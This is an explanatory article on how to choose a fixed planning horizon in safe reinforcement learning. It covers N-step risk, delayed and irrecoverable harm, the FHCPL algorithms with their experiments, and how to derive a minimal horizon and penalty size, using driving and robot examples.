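# Choosing a fixed planning horizon in safe reinforcement learning

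## What a planning horizon is and why delayed harm makes it matter

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to keep harm rare. An action can cause harm long after the agent takes it, so the designer has to decide how far ahead the agent should count harm. That distance is the planning horizon, and many designs set it to a fixed number of future steps, N.

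The basic terms can be illustrated with a car approaching a stalled van. Time runs in steps, here of half a second. The state describes the situation at one step, in this case the car's speed, say 20 metres per second, and its distance from the van, say 60 metres. An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as braking or holding speed. The policy is the agent's rule for acting. *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (De Asis, Chan and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the probability of taking each action in each state. After every action the agent receives a new state and a reward, a number that measures progress on the task. The car might earn one point for every ten metres it covers. The return is the sum of future rewards. It usually includes a discount factor, γ, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay.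 With γ = 0.9, a point delayed by three steps counts as 0.729.

An unsafe state is one the agent should never enter, and the designer has to list such states in advance. *FHCPL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023), a paper on safe learning for industrial settings, gives examples of what these might be, such as collisions for a mobile robot and lines carrying too much current for a power grid. A cost is a number that records harm as it happens. For the car, it is 1 at the step when it hits the van and 0 at every other step.

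A designer could do without a separate cost and simply subtract a large penalty from the reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why this is unreliable. If a collision costs 100 points, an agent may still choose to collide when it expects to gain more than that elsewhere, or when its estimates are poor in unfamiliar states. The usual remedy is the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, which depend only on the present state and action. The constrained version adds the cost and puts a limit on it:

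$$\max_{\pi}\; E_{\pi}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E_{\pi}\left[c_0+\gamma c_1+\gamma^2 c_2+\cdots\right] \le C$$

Here π is the policy, E is the average over the ways events can unfold under that policy, r and c are the reward and cost at the step shown by their subscript, and C is the cost limit. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted reward among those whose expected discounted cost stays within C. Some versions discount cost and reward at different rates. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, gives cost its own discount factor.

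How strict the limit is depends on the scale of the sum. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) points out that many safety tasks apply the limit to a plain, undiscounted total over an episode, whereas the formula above discounts. Suppose each step the car spends too close to another vehicle adds 1 to the sum, and the limit is 25. Over an episode of 1,000 steps without discounting, the car may drive too close 2.5 percent of the time. With γ = 0.99 and a drive that never ends, the same limit allows 25 percent.

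In the discounted formula the cost sum also runs over the whole future. Lin and colleagues object that unsafe behaviour in the remote future can affect what the agent does now, making it too cautious to earn a good return. They replace the sum with the N-step risk, the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next N steps, and require it to stay below a threshold. This constraint leaves out everything after step N, and whether that is safe depends on how long harm takes to arrive.

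### Delayed cost

A delayed cost is harm that appears many steps after the action that caused it. Suppose the car can brake at 5 metres per second squared and cannot steer around the van. From 20 metres per second, it needs 40 metres to stop. If it is still going that fast less than 40 metres from the van, the cost at that step is still 0, but the car has entered an irrecoverable state, meaning that it is not yet unsafe but no action can prevent the crash.

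Suppose the agent measures risk over the next N steps, assuming it holds its speed of ten metres per step. With N = 3, it first predicts the collision when the van is 30 metres away, and full braking from there still ends in an impact at 10 metres per second. With N = 5, it predicts the collision at 50 metres and can stop with ten metres to spare. The two agents can have the same brakes, policy class and risk threshold, and differ only in N.

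Legged robots have the same problem. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, describe how a slight foot scuff or a poor recovery step may violate no safety constraint at the time but, several steps later, leave the robot in a state from which it cannot recover. A safety rule that checks only the next step misses such failures.

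Forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they reach, so the largest N the computer can handle may not be the best choice. In the truck-driving simulation in *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (Hamze, Houshmand and colleagues, 2026), the controller predicts where other vehicles will be, and any error in a measured speed causes a position error that grows in proportion to the time elapsed. If the speed is wrong by half a metre per second, the predicted position is wrong by one metre after two seconds. After 100 seconds, which is 200 steps for the car in the example, it is wrong by 50 metres, more than enough for the controller to predict a crash in a clear lane or a clear lane where there will be a crash. A car that gave full weight to such predictions might slow down to avoid a collision that was never going to happen.

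### Four lengths with one name

Papers use "horizon" for at least four different lengths, so it is easy to take a number from one paper and use it for the wrong length in another.

One meaning of "horizon" is the length of an episode, which runs from one reset of the environment to the next. For the car, an episode might be a drive of 1,000 steps. The documentation of imitation, a software library for learning from demonstrations, uses "fixed horizon" in this sense. It recommends environments in which every episode has the same length over those in which episodes end on success or failure. That advice is unrelated to how far ahead an agent should count risk.

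The reward horizon is how far ahead the agent counts reward. A discount factor implies a reward horizon, but there is more than one convention for calculating it. *POMRL* (2022), a paper on learning to plan, uses 1/(1 − γ), which gives 100 steps for γ = 0.99. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) instead uses the number of steps that contain all but a small share ε of the total discount weight. This is the logarithm of ε to the base γ, rounded up, which gives 299 steps for the same discount factor and a share of 5 percent.

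The risk horizon, N, is the number of future steps over which the agent's risk is measured. It can be set independently of the reward horizon. In Ju and colleagues' problem statement, reward accumulates with discounting over an episode of T steps, while the robot must stay within the safe set for each of the next H steps, where H is their symbol for the risk horizon. A car with γ = 0.99 and N = 5 gives substantial weight to the points it will earn 60 steps from now by arriving early, but none to a crash six steps from now. The time a horizon covers also depends on how long each step lasts. A horizon of 25 steps is half a second for the robot but would be 12.5 seconds for the car.

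The last of the four is the number of steps that an online planner simulates. In model predictive control, the planner simulates a sequence of actions in a model of the world, carries out the first action and then plans again from the new state. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) describes a safe version that admits only sequences whose predicted cumulative cost stays below a threshold. Limited computing time keeps the simulation short, usually much shorter than the task. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) warns that a trajectory that looks acceptable within the simulated steps may still lead to a violation later.

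A planner with a short simulation can still account for later harm by adding an estimate of what follows its last simulated step. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this as extending the planner's effective horizon past the steps it works through. Hamze and colleagues tested such an estimate with a simulated truck on a three-lane highway, running 100 episodes for each controller. A planner that looked one step ahead and ignored the rest collided in 86 percent of episodes. Close behind a slow vehicle, it rated braking as worse than changing lanes, even when another slow vehicle occupied the next lane. The same planner had no collisions when it added a learned estimate of later cost. The learned policy also had no collisions when it drove without a planner.

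Simulating more steps was not a reliable substitute for the learned estimate. A second simulated step brought the plain planner's collisions to zero. But a one-step planner that estimated later cost by simulating a simple driving rule for 10 further steps still collided in 39 percent of episodes, and in 43 percent with 20 further steps. The researchers attributed this to the rule, which predicted a safer future than the one that occurred. These results show that how far the planner simulates and how far ahead it counts cost are separate choices. They do not show what N should be, because the learned estimate covered a discounted future with no fixed end.

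### How N acts without a planner

An agent can simulate nothing and still act as if it had looked ahead, as the truck's learned policy does. Newcomers often find this odd. The looking ahead happened during training, which left a number attached to each state.

De Asis and colleagues showed how to learn such a number for a window of fixed length. Their method estimates how much reward a policy will collect over the next h steps. The one-step value is the expected immediate reward, the two-step value is the immediate reward plus the one-step value of the next state, and so on. Each estimate is updated using only the estimate for the next shorter window and the immediate reward. This makes learning more stable than in standard methods, where an error in a value can feed back into its own update. Replacing reward with cost gives an estimate of harm over the next N steps.

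Ju and colleagues take a more direct route. They record the robot's runs, then label each moment by whether the robot failed within the next H steps. They train a neural network, the safety critic, to predict this label from the situation at that moment. When the robot acts, a filter uses the critic's output to make risky actions safer. Lin and colleagues use their risk critics only in training, to determine which policy changes are acceptable. The finished policy maps a state to an action in a single pass, with no simulation and no explicit N. Training with a different N would still have produced a different policy. N therefore determines how early the controller brakes, but someone who inspects only the deployed controller may find no sign of it.

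### A moving window and a running clock

A fixed horizon moves forward with the agent. At step 10, a five-step horizon covers steps 11 to 15, and at step 11 it covers steps 12 to 16. The time left in an episode, by contrast, shrinks to zero. Lin and colleagues distinguish "fixed-horizon" from "finite-horizon" for this reason, though not every author does.

An agent that knows how much time remains has reason to change its behaviour as the end approaches. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a two-state problem. The agent can wait for no reward, or jump for a reward of 1 into a trap that gives a penalty of 1 at every later step. If the episode ends after a known number of steps, the best policy is to wait and jump at the last moment, because the penalties would then come after the end. Similarly, a simulated hopping robot that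 could observe the remaining time learned to throw itself forward at the finish and fall, which gained it some distance. That policy is useless for a robot that has to keep hopping afterwards.

A moving window has no last moment of this kind, but it can make an agent put off reward forever. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes an agent that counts reward over a constant horizon of two steps. It can take 1/2 now or wait one step and take 2/3, so it waits. At the next step, waiting again offers a larger reward, so the agent keeps waiting and never collects anything. Agents with a fixed end date or ordinary discounting do not revise their plans in this way. The paper adds that serious cases seem rare in game-playing programs, which commonly search to a fixed depth.

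Their example concerns reward, but in the constrained problem of Lin and colleagues the reward keeps its ordinary discount, so only the risk constraint can cause a change of plan. This happens to the car with N = 3. At 40 metres, holding speed looks free of risk, but at 30 metres it looks certain to end in a crash. Banks also use moving windows. Cohen and Elliott (2009), in *Time consistency and moving horizons in risk measures*, cite the Basel II accords, under which regulators calculate market risk over ten days and credit risk over one year. They prove for a simple investment problem that decisions based on a moving window are not, in general, consistent over time.

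The end of an episode can cut the planning horizon short. The fixed-horizon sum of De Asis and colleagues stops when the episode ends if that comes before step h, so it covers fewer steps near the end of every episode. This is correct if the task really ends there. If the time limit exists only to make training convenient, the sum leaves out any later harm, and the final states look safer than they are. For reward, Pardo and colleagues recommend that the learner treat such a cut-off as an interruption and fill in the missing future with its own estimate. Risk estimates should handle the cut-off in the same way.

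An agent is usually expected to become more cautious as its risk horizon, N, gets longer. Lin and colleagues state this expectation and advise a larger N where harm is rare or long delayed. The expectation holds only if the agent can estimate distant risk reasonably well. Even then, a longer horizon can make the agent bolder in designs where it gives the agent time to reach a safe stop.

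## Writing the fixed-horizon constraint and training a policy to meet it

Lin and colleagues introduced the use of N to set how cautious an agent is, in a system they call fixed-horizon constrained policy learning (FHCPL). They wrote two algorithms for training an agent under a limit on N-step risk, one for tasks small enough to list every state in a table and one for tasks that need neural networks. The two algorithms use N differently, and the guarantees for the tabular one do not apply to the neural-network one.

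### Computing N-step risk

Let V_N(s) stand for the N-step risk of a policy π from a safe state s, which is the probability that at least one of the next N states is unsafe. It follows a recursion:

$$V_N(s)=E_{\pi}\left[c+V_{N-1}(s')\right],\qquad V_0(s)=0$$

Here s′ is the next state, and the immediate cost c is 1 if s′ is unsafe and 0 otherwise. The risk with N steps left is therefore c plus the expected risk with N − 1 steps left.

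Suppose a car follows a fixed policy on a wet road. When the road ahead is Clear, it stays Clear at the next step with probability 0.9, and the car gets Close to another vehicle with probability 0.1. From Close, the car returns to Clear or starts Skidding, each with probability 0.5. From Skidding, it crashes with probability 0.4 and otherwise stops permanently. The crash is the only unsafe state.

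| State now | V₁ | V₂ | V₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Close | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Skidding | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With one step left, only a skidding car can crash. With two steps left, a car that is Close has a risk of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20. With three steps left, a car on a Clear road has a risk of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.02. If the designer allows a risk of 0.01 from Clear, the policy meets this limit with N = 2 but not with N = 3. Over an unlimited future, the risk from Clear is 0.40, because the car will eventually skid.

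The cost c already records a crash, so the unsafe state must add no further risk during the recursion, or the crash would be counted twice. Lin and colleagues hold the unsafe state's value at 0 until the calculation ends, then set it to 1.

For a given policy, the risk never falls as N grows, because a crash within two steps is also a crash within three. The difference between V_N and V_{N−1} is the probability that the first unsafe state comes at exactly step N. From Clear, that probability is 0.02 at step three and 0.018 at step four.

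Any policy whose three-step risk is within the threshold therefore also has a two-step risk within it. If the designer raises N without changing the threshold, some permitted policies may be ruled out and no new ones can be permitted, so the best achievable reward stays the same or falls. This is why one might expect a longer horizon to make an agent more cautious. But the argument assumes that training finds the best permitted policy, which practical algorithms often fail to do.

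### Learning the risk from experience

An agent seldom knows the transition probabilities, so it has to estimate risk from the steps it takes. The fixed-horizon temporal-difference learning of De Asis and colleagues, which Lin and colleagues cite as the source of the fixed-horizon idea, does this for reward. With cost in place of reward, the update after each step is

$$V_k(s)\leftarrow V_k(s)+\alpha\left[c+V_{k-1}(s')-V_k(s)\right],\qquad k=1,\dots,N$$

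where α is a small step size. Suppose the car's current two-step estimate for Close is 0.10, its one-step estimate for Skidding is 0.40, and α is 0.1. If the car now goes from Close to Skidding, the estimate for Close rises to 0.10 + 0.1 × (0.40 − 0.10) = 0.13.

The method needs a separate estimate for every window length up to N. Richard Sutton described the procedure in 1988 but did not test it, because the computation grows in proportion to the horizon. De Asis and colleagues respond that a computer can make the updates in parallel and that one neural network can output all the estimates. A designer who needs only the estimate for the longest window can also learn estimates at intervals instead of for every length. With a horizon of 100 steps and intervals of ten, the agent learns ten estimates and performs 19 operations per step instead of 100. This saving is available when the agent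 evaluates a fixed policy, as it does for N-step risk, but requires further approximation when the agent looks for the best action at each window length.

If all the estimates are kept, someone choosing N can see where a shorter window would cut off the distribution of harm over time. Subtracting each estimate from the next gives the probability that harm first occurs at each step, as in the example above.

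De Asis and colleagues tested their method on reward only. They first tried a seven-state problem that other researchers use to show that standard temporal-difference learning can diverge. Their method, predicting 100 steps ahead, converged to the correct values in 1,000 runs. In the game LunarLander, an agent with a 64-step horizon learned more steadily than a standard deep learning agent over 30 runs.

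Their maze experiment is more directly relevant to the length of the horizon. The agent had to reach an exit, but 75 percent of the time a random action replaced the one it chose. The shortest route took 14 steps, and even the best policy needed about 62 on average. A horizon of 16 steps did considerably better than 32 or 48, while a horizon of 8 did badly. The researchers had expected long predictions to do worse in such a random environment because distant outcomes vary so much. Risk estimates are subject to the same problem, but the maze had no costs, so we can't tell from this experiment how severe it would be.

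### The tabular algorithm

Policy iteration alternates between evaluating a policy and switching to actions that look better under that evaluation. Lin and colleagues run it in two stages. The safety stage finds a policy that meets the constraint, and the reward stage improves that policy.

The safety stage does not use reward. In every state, the agent switches to the action with the lowest risk over the whole future, computed with a cost discount factor just below 1. N affects only when the stage ends, which is when the N-step risk is at or below the threshold h in every safe state. A larger N makes this condition harder to meet.

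The discount factor has to be very close to 1 for the proof to work. If every run ends within T steps, a crash at the last step keeps a weight of γ̄ to the power T − 1, where γ̄ is the cost discount factor. Discounting therefore cannot shrink the risk by more than that. If the discounted risk is below h by at least a margin ε in every state, the undiscounted risk is also within h as long as

$$\bar{\gamma}\ge(1-\varepsilon)^{1/(T-1)}$$

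For runs of 100 steps and a margin of 0.005, the discount factor must be about 0.99995.

The proof assumes that every policy ends the run within T steps and that some policy has a whole-future risk below h from every safe state. The second assumption is strong because an irrecoverable state has a risk of 1 under any policy, so the safe set cannot contain one. The car approaching the stalled van at 20 metres per second with 35 metres to go would have to count as unsafe, although it has not hit anything. A designer who could list all such states would have little need for a long horizon, because looking one step ahead would be enough to avoid them if the car responded predictably.

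The assumption also covers the whole future, not just the N steps in the constraint. If N is ten, a walking robot that is bound to fall eventually might still have a very low risk of falling within those ten steps. It could meet the constraint, but the guarantee would not apply to it.

In the reward stage, the agent picks the most rewarding action in each state from those that do not raise the risk at any window length up to N:

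$$\pi'(s)=\arg\max_{a}Q(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad Q_k(s,a)\le V_k(s),\quad k=1,\dots,N$$

Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. Q_k(s, a) is the k-step risk of doing the same.

The shorter windows must be checked as well as the full one. Suppose N = 3 and an action on the Clear road has an acceptable three-step risk. That risk was calculated with the old policy making the next two decisions, but the new policy will make them and may behave differently once the car is Close. The three-step risk is guaranteed not to rise only if the new policy's two-step risk has not risen in any state the car might reach next. The two-step risk depends on the one-step risk in the same way. Lin and colleagues prove that when all N conditions hold, no update raises the N-step risk or lowers the expected reward in any state.

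The reward stage does not use the threshold h, so how much of the allowed risk the final policy takes depends on where the safety stage stopped. If the safety stage ends with a policy that has no risk, the final policy has none either, even when h permits 1 percent, whereas if it stops at a risk of 0.9 percent, the final policy may keep that risk. This is one way the algorithm can settle on a policy that is only locally optimal. Lin and colleagues report that the algorithm is guaranteed to find the global optimum when h = 0, where there is no allowance to leave unused.

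Raising N by one adds a condition in every state, so for a given starting policy it can only shrink the set of permitted actions.

### The neural-network algorithm

A neural network cannot easily satisfy N conditions in every state. The version for continuous tasks, fixed-horizon constrained policy optimization (FHCPO), requires only that the N-step risk averaged over safe states not exceed h.

A policy can meet a threshold on average risk and still exceed it in some states. Suppose the car is on a Clear road 90 percent of the time, Close for 8 percent and Skidding for 2 percent. Its average three-step risk is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.20 + 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.042. The policy meets a threshold of 0.05, although the risk is four times that when the car is Close and eight times that when it is Skidding. The tabular algorithm would reject this policy.

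At each update, the algorithm looks for the policy change that most increases reward while keeping the predicted average risk within h. The new policy must also stay close to the old one, within a "trust region", because the predictions are reliable only for small changes. The algorithm treats reward and risk as linear functions of the change, so it can solve for the update directly.

The algorithm uses three networks called critics. Given a state, one estimates future discounted reward, one the N-step risk and one the (N − 1)-step risk. The algorithm uses both risk critics to judge a single step. It adds the immediate cost to the (N − 1)-step risk of the new state, then subtracts the N-step risk of the old state. If the car goes from Clear to Close with N = 3, the result is 0 + 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18, so this step was much riskier than the policy's average from Clear. Each risk critic learns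 from the total cost over the next N or N − 1 steps of recorded runs. The algorithm needs three critics however large N is, whereas the tabular algorithm stores a risk table for every window length.

N is a less exact cut-off here than in the table. To predict how an update will change the risk, the algorithm adds up the results of this calculation over the next N steps. An exact formula would shorten the window by one at each step, so that all the windows ended at the same step. Lin and colleagues use the full N-step window every time, as an approximation for small updates, so the last window extends to step 2N − 1. With N = 10, harm 19 steps away can influence an update even though the measured risk stops at step 10.

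A long window also makes the prediction less reliable. The formula weights each recorded sequence by the product of N ratios, each comparing how likely the new and old policies are to take the recorded action. If every ratio is 1.1, the product is 2.6 for N = 10 and 117 for N = 50. A few sequences can then dominate the estimate unless the policy changes very little at each update.

### What the experiments measured

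Lin and colleagues tested the tabular algorithm in a small grid with a target worth 5 points, an unsafe end state also worth 5 points as a decoy, and another unsafe square. With h = 0.01, the algorithm found the optimal policy. Ordinary policy iteration and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method with no safety constraint, earned high returns but had many collisions. A tabular version of constrained policy optimization (CPO), a widely used method that limits discounted cost over the whole future, had few collisions but earned low returns.

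They then ran the neural-network version on four continuous tasks with ten random seeds each. They compared it with PPO and three constrained methods: CPO, interior-point policy optimization (IPO) and projection-based constrained policy optimization (PCPO).

| Task | Result for the fixed-horizon method | Results for the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | Met the constraint with a higher reward than CPO, IPO and PCPO | PPO earned most and collided most |
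| Gather | Met the constraint with the highest reward | All met the constraint, including PPO, because the reward already penalised unsafe behaviour |
| Safe-Push | Met the constraint with a high reward | IPO had almost no collisions but a low reward, and PPO had the most collisions |
| Safe-Reach | Broke the constraint, with a relatively low collision rate | All broke the constraint |

In Safe-Reach, unsafe regions surround the target, and collision rates rose during training as the agents learned to rush towards it. Limiting the horizon did not solve that problem.

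The reported collision rate is the share of steps that the agent spends in unsafe states, which differs from the N-step risk in the constraint. If unsafe steps occurred independently, an agent that was unsafe on 12 percent of steps would have a ten-step risk of 72 percent. Unsafe steps usually come in clusters, so the actual risk would be lower, but it can't be calculated from the collision rate alone.

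The researchers varied N in Safe-Push and left the other settings alone. As N grew, both the return and the collision rate fell, as they had predicted. But the collision rate stayed near 0.12, so N had only a weak effect on measured safety in this task. The researchers tested only one task and did not vary how long harm took to arrive, so their results cannot show how large N must be when harm is delayed. The detailed parameter settings are in an online appendix, but a designer could not simply copy them to a task with a different step length or a different delay.

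Lin and colleagues did not test their advice to use a larger N for sparse or long-delayed costs. The stalled van example shows why the advice makes sense for delayed costs. When costs are sparse, a larger N gives the risk critic more examples of states followed by harm, even when the harm follows immediately from its cause. If harm occurs about once in 1,000 steps, roughly 0.5 percent of recorded states have harm within the next five steps, against about 5 percent within the next 50.

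### The comparison with CPO

Lin and colleagues concluded that loosening CPO's cost limit or lowering its cost discount factor would hardly bring CPO up to the performance of their method. They tried both in Safe-Push. With a cost limit of 6, CPO had a collision rate of 0.01 and a low return. Higher limits brought more reward and more collisions. With a cost discount factor of 0.96, the agent ignored risk altogether.

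The evidence for that conclusion is weak because the discussion does not compare the methods at equal risk. A CPO agent that is unsafe on 1 percent of steps should earn less than a fixed-horizon agent that is unsafe on about 12 percent, so the difference in reward may come only from the difference in risk. A fairer test would find the cost limit at which CPO also has a collision rate of 0.12, then compare the returns. Such a limit may well exist, since CPO's collision rate rises with its cost limit. The result for the discount factor has a similar weakness, because lowering the discount factor while the cost limit stays fixed also loosens the constraint. The agent may have ignored risk because the limit had become too easy to meet.

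The experiments show that a fixed-horizon constraint can produce a useful policy in several tasks, and that changing N affects reward and collisions as expected in one of them. They do not establish that a fixed horizon gives a better trade-off than a well-tuned limit on discounted cost.

### A driving planner with separate limits

Four of the five researchers who developed FHCPL also applied the fixed-horizon constraint to driving. In *Motion Planner with Fixed-Horizon Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Complex Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated car to change lanes, wait at a red light and turn right at a Boston intersection. They set N to 10 steps of 0.1 seconds, so the window covered one second. The car had one limit for collisions and traffic violations and another for jerks (moments of uncomfortable acceleration).

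Each limit applies to the average cost per step in the window. Unlike the probability of entering an unsafe state, this average can fall as N grows. If the only cost comes from a collision at the first step, the average is 1 for N = 1 and 0.1 for N = 10. This doesn't matter for the safety limit here, because the researchers set it to 0, and the average is 0 only if no collision or violation occurs. They set the comfort limit to 0.1, or about one jerk per second.

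Training used dual ascent, which gives each constraint a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier. The weight rises when the cost is over the limit and falls when it is under, and the agent maximises reward minus the weighted costs. The limit on the cost of unsafe driving was 0, and that cost could not be negative, so its weight could never fall.

The researchers also trained versions without one of the limits and a version that counted cost over an infinite horizon.

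| Version | Total reward | Collisions and violations | Jerks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both limits, N = 10 | 262.3 | 0 | 18 |
| Both limits, infinite horizon | 229.7 | 0 | 11 |
| No comfort limit | 274.9 | 0 | 33 |
| No safety limit | 277.2 | 21 | 17 |

The two versions with both limits had equal safety costs, which makes this a better comparison than the one with CPO. The fixed-horizon version got 14 percent more reward and had no collisions, but its ride was rougher. It had 18 jerks in a trip of about 262 steps, or 7 percent of steps, which is within the 10 percent that the designers allowed. The infinite-horizon version was therefore smoother than they required. The table gives a single figure for each version with no measure of spread, so some of the difference could be chance.

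A one-second window is short for a car that reached 19.9 metres per second. At the braking rate assumed for the car approaching the van, stopping from that speed takes about four seconds. One second may have been enough in the simulation because the planner chooses the car's position 0.1 seconds later and the study leaves out vehicle control. The simulated car may therefore be able to stop much faster than a real one, in which case harm would follow soon after the decision that caused it. Using N = 10 at this step length for a real car would need separate justification.

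### When training estimates a different sum

Even when a constraint limits the undiscounted cost of a finite episode, popular algorithms train the agent using a formula for discounted cost over an infinite future to predict the effect of each update. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) measured the resulting error in a simple environment where cost depended only on the agent's position along a line. The error was sometimes larger than the change in cost that the formula was supposed to predict.

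Their alternative calculates how the finite total responds to small changes in the policy's parameters, θ. For a small update δ, the predicted cost is

$$\hat{J}_C(\theta+\delta)=J_C(\theta)+\delta^{\top}\nabla_{\theta}J_C(\theta)$$

The last term multiplies the update by the slope of the total cost, which the algorithm computes by tracing each parameter's effect through every step of a simulated run. The maximum error grows with the square of the update's size, so halving the update cuts the maximum error to about a quarter. The algorithm therefore makes smaller updates when its predictions become inaccurate or when the cost nears the limit.

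Dai and colleagues compared this algorithm with six others on four simulated control tasks. They counted how often updates broke the constraint when the policy was near the limit. Their algorithm had the lowest rate in every task, ranging from 4 to 14 percent of updates. CPO's rate was 6 percent when balancing a pole on a cart, 31 percent when moving a jointed arm and 25 percent with a four-legged robot. In the fourth task, which used a running robot, CPO never found the best policy within the limit.

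The method needs a simulator through which it can calculate such slopes. If none is available, the agent can learn a model of the environment and use that, but this takes more computing time and makes the slopes less accurate. The horizon is also the whole episode, so the number of steps left shrinks as the episode runs, and the critics need the current time step as an input. FHCPO avoids the mismatch in a different way, by training its critics to estimate undiscounted N-step totals directly from recorded runs. Anyone judging a choice of N should check which total the training algorithm estimates. If it uses a discounted substitute, the N in the problem statement may have little effect on how the agent behaves.

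### Other ways to limit future risk

More recent work still limits future risk, but not always over a single moving window. *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2024) gives a car both a short-term and a long-term safety constraint, partly to make its exploration during training safer. In the driving simulator MetaDrive, this approach had a higher success rate than earlier methods. The designer no longer has to choose one N for both immediate and distant hazards, but has two constraints to tune.

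*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study with humanoid and aerial robots, requires the robot to stay in a safe set for an entire finite horizon with at least a chosen probability. Its theory allows different horizons for safety and the objective. The paper also notes that a limit on expected cost can guarantee a limit on the probability of leaving the safe set, but the two are not equivalent. If a robot enters an unsafe area in one run out of 100 and stays there for five steps, its probability of leaving the safe set is 0.01, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.05. The robot would meet a limit of 0.01 on the probability but exceed the same limit on expected unsafe steps. The two figures agree in the N-step risk of Lin and colleagues because counting stops at the first unsafe state.

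Ju and colleagues' robot also relies on its safety critic while running, so an error in the critic or a badly chosen horizon affects the trained policy and also directly affects each corrected action.

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the fixed cut-off with a random horizon, which always has probability γ of extending one more step. A violation can end the agent's "survival" in the model, after which neither reward nor further survival counts. The constraint sets a minimum probability of surviving to the random horizon. With γ = 0.9, a violation that ends survival at step 10 lowers this probability by 0.35, and one at step 20 lowers it by 0.12. With a fixed window of N = 10, only the violation at step 10 would count, and it would count in full.

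This design is simpler to train in that it needs no separate estimates for each window length. Once the designer fixes the weight given to risk, the problem reduces to maximising a single return with a constant added to every reward. However, the constraint is an average over short and long horizons, and the paper warns that it does not guarantee safety at every moment. The event that ends survival in the model also may not coincide with a robot's physical failure.

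## Finding the shortest horizon that sees harm in time

An agent needs to predict a violation early enough to prevent it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2021) worked out how far ahead the agent must look. The required horizon depends on how quickly harm follows once it has become unavoidable, not on the length of the task.

### Irrecoverable states and H*

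Thomas and colleagues start with a deterministic system, in which the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. The designer has to list the unsafe states but not the irrecoverable ones, from which every sequence of actions eventually reaches an unsafe state. Listing the irrecoverable states would require detailed knowledge of how actions change the system's state. Thomas and colleagues assume only that there is some number H* such that, from any irrecoverable state, every sequence of actions reaches an unsafe state within H* steps.

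Suppose the agent is in a recoverable state and considers an action that leads to an irrecoverable one. The action takes one step, and the violation follows at most H* steps later. If the agent checks every continuation for H* + 1 steps, it finds a violation in all of them and rejects the action. Some other action must lead to a recoverable state, because otherwise the present state would be irrecoverable. The agent takes that action and repeats the check from the next state. With exact predictions, a look-ahead of H* + 1 steps therefore keeps the agent safe however long the task lasts.

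Lin and colleagues count steps in the same way for their N-step risk. The first of the N states is the one the next action leads to, so N should be at least H* + 1.

### How far the car must look

A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared from 20 metres per second needs 40 metres to stop, like the car approaching the stalled van. Its average speed while braking is 10 metres per second, so stopping takes 4 seconds, or 40 steps if the car makes a decision every 0.1 seconds.

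If the car cannot steer around an obstacle slightly less than 40 metres away, a collision is already unavoidable, but hard braking can postpone it for almost 4 seconds. H* is therefore 40, and N should be 41. The extra step matters when the obstacle is 41.99 metres away. The car can still stop, but holding its speed for one more step reduces the distance to 39.99 metres. Full braking from there ends in a very gentle collision during the 40th step of braking, which is the 41st step counting the one at constant speed.

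Suppose the agent looks only 1 second ahead, so N = 10. In 1 second of full braking, the car covers 17.5 metres and slows to 15 metres per second. An agent that checks whether full braking would avoid a crash therefore predicts no crash until the obstacle is 17.5 metres away, and then hits it at 15 metres per second even under full braking. A stricter risk threshold would not have helped, because at 30 metres the ten-step risk under full braking is 0, which satisfies any threshold.

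A horizon of five half-second steps was enough for the car approaching the stalled van, although its H* was eight. That agent assumed it would hold its speed. Without braking, the car crashes from 40 metres away after 2 seconds instead of 4, so a shorter window is enough to reveal the crash. N-step risk always depends on the policy used to predict it, and a reckless policy reaches harm sooner. But once training has taught the agent to brake, though too late, the predicted crash happens later and may fall outside the window. A horizon of H* + 1 is long enough for any policy. A shorter one may be enough for a particular policy, but the designer has to check that policy.

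H* is also the maximum over all the irrecoverable states the agent could enter. If the same car can reach 30 metres per second, it needs 6 seconds and 90 metres to stop from that speed, and H* rises to 60. The designer should calculate H* from the car's top speed, even if the car rarely reaches it.

### How large a penalty must be

Thomas and colleagues enforce safety with a penalty instead of a constraint. They treat an unsafe state as a trap where the agent stays forever and receives a reward of −C at every step. C must be large enough that entering an irrecoverable state is never worthwhile.

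Let every ordinary reward lie between r_min and r_max. At best, an action that leads to an irrecoverable state earns r_max for H* steps and −C from then on. At worst, a safe action earns r_min forever. The safe action is always better if

$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^{H^*})-C\gamma^{H^*}}{1-\gamma}<\frac{r_{\min}}{1-\gamma}$$

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ and solving for C gives

$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}}-r_{\max}$$

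The table shows the result for rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99. The last column expresses the endless penalty as a single penalty at the moment of violation.

| H* | C must exceed | Equivalent single penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 173 |
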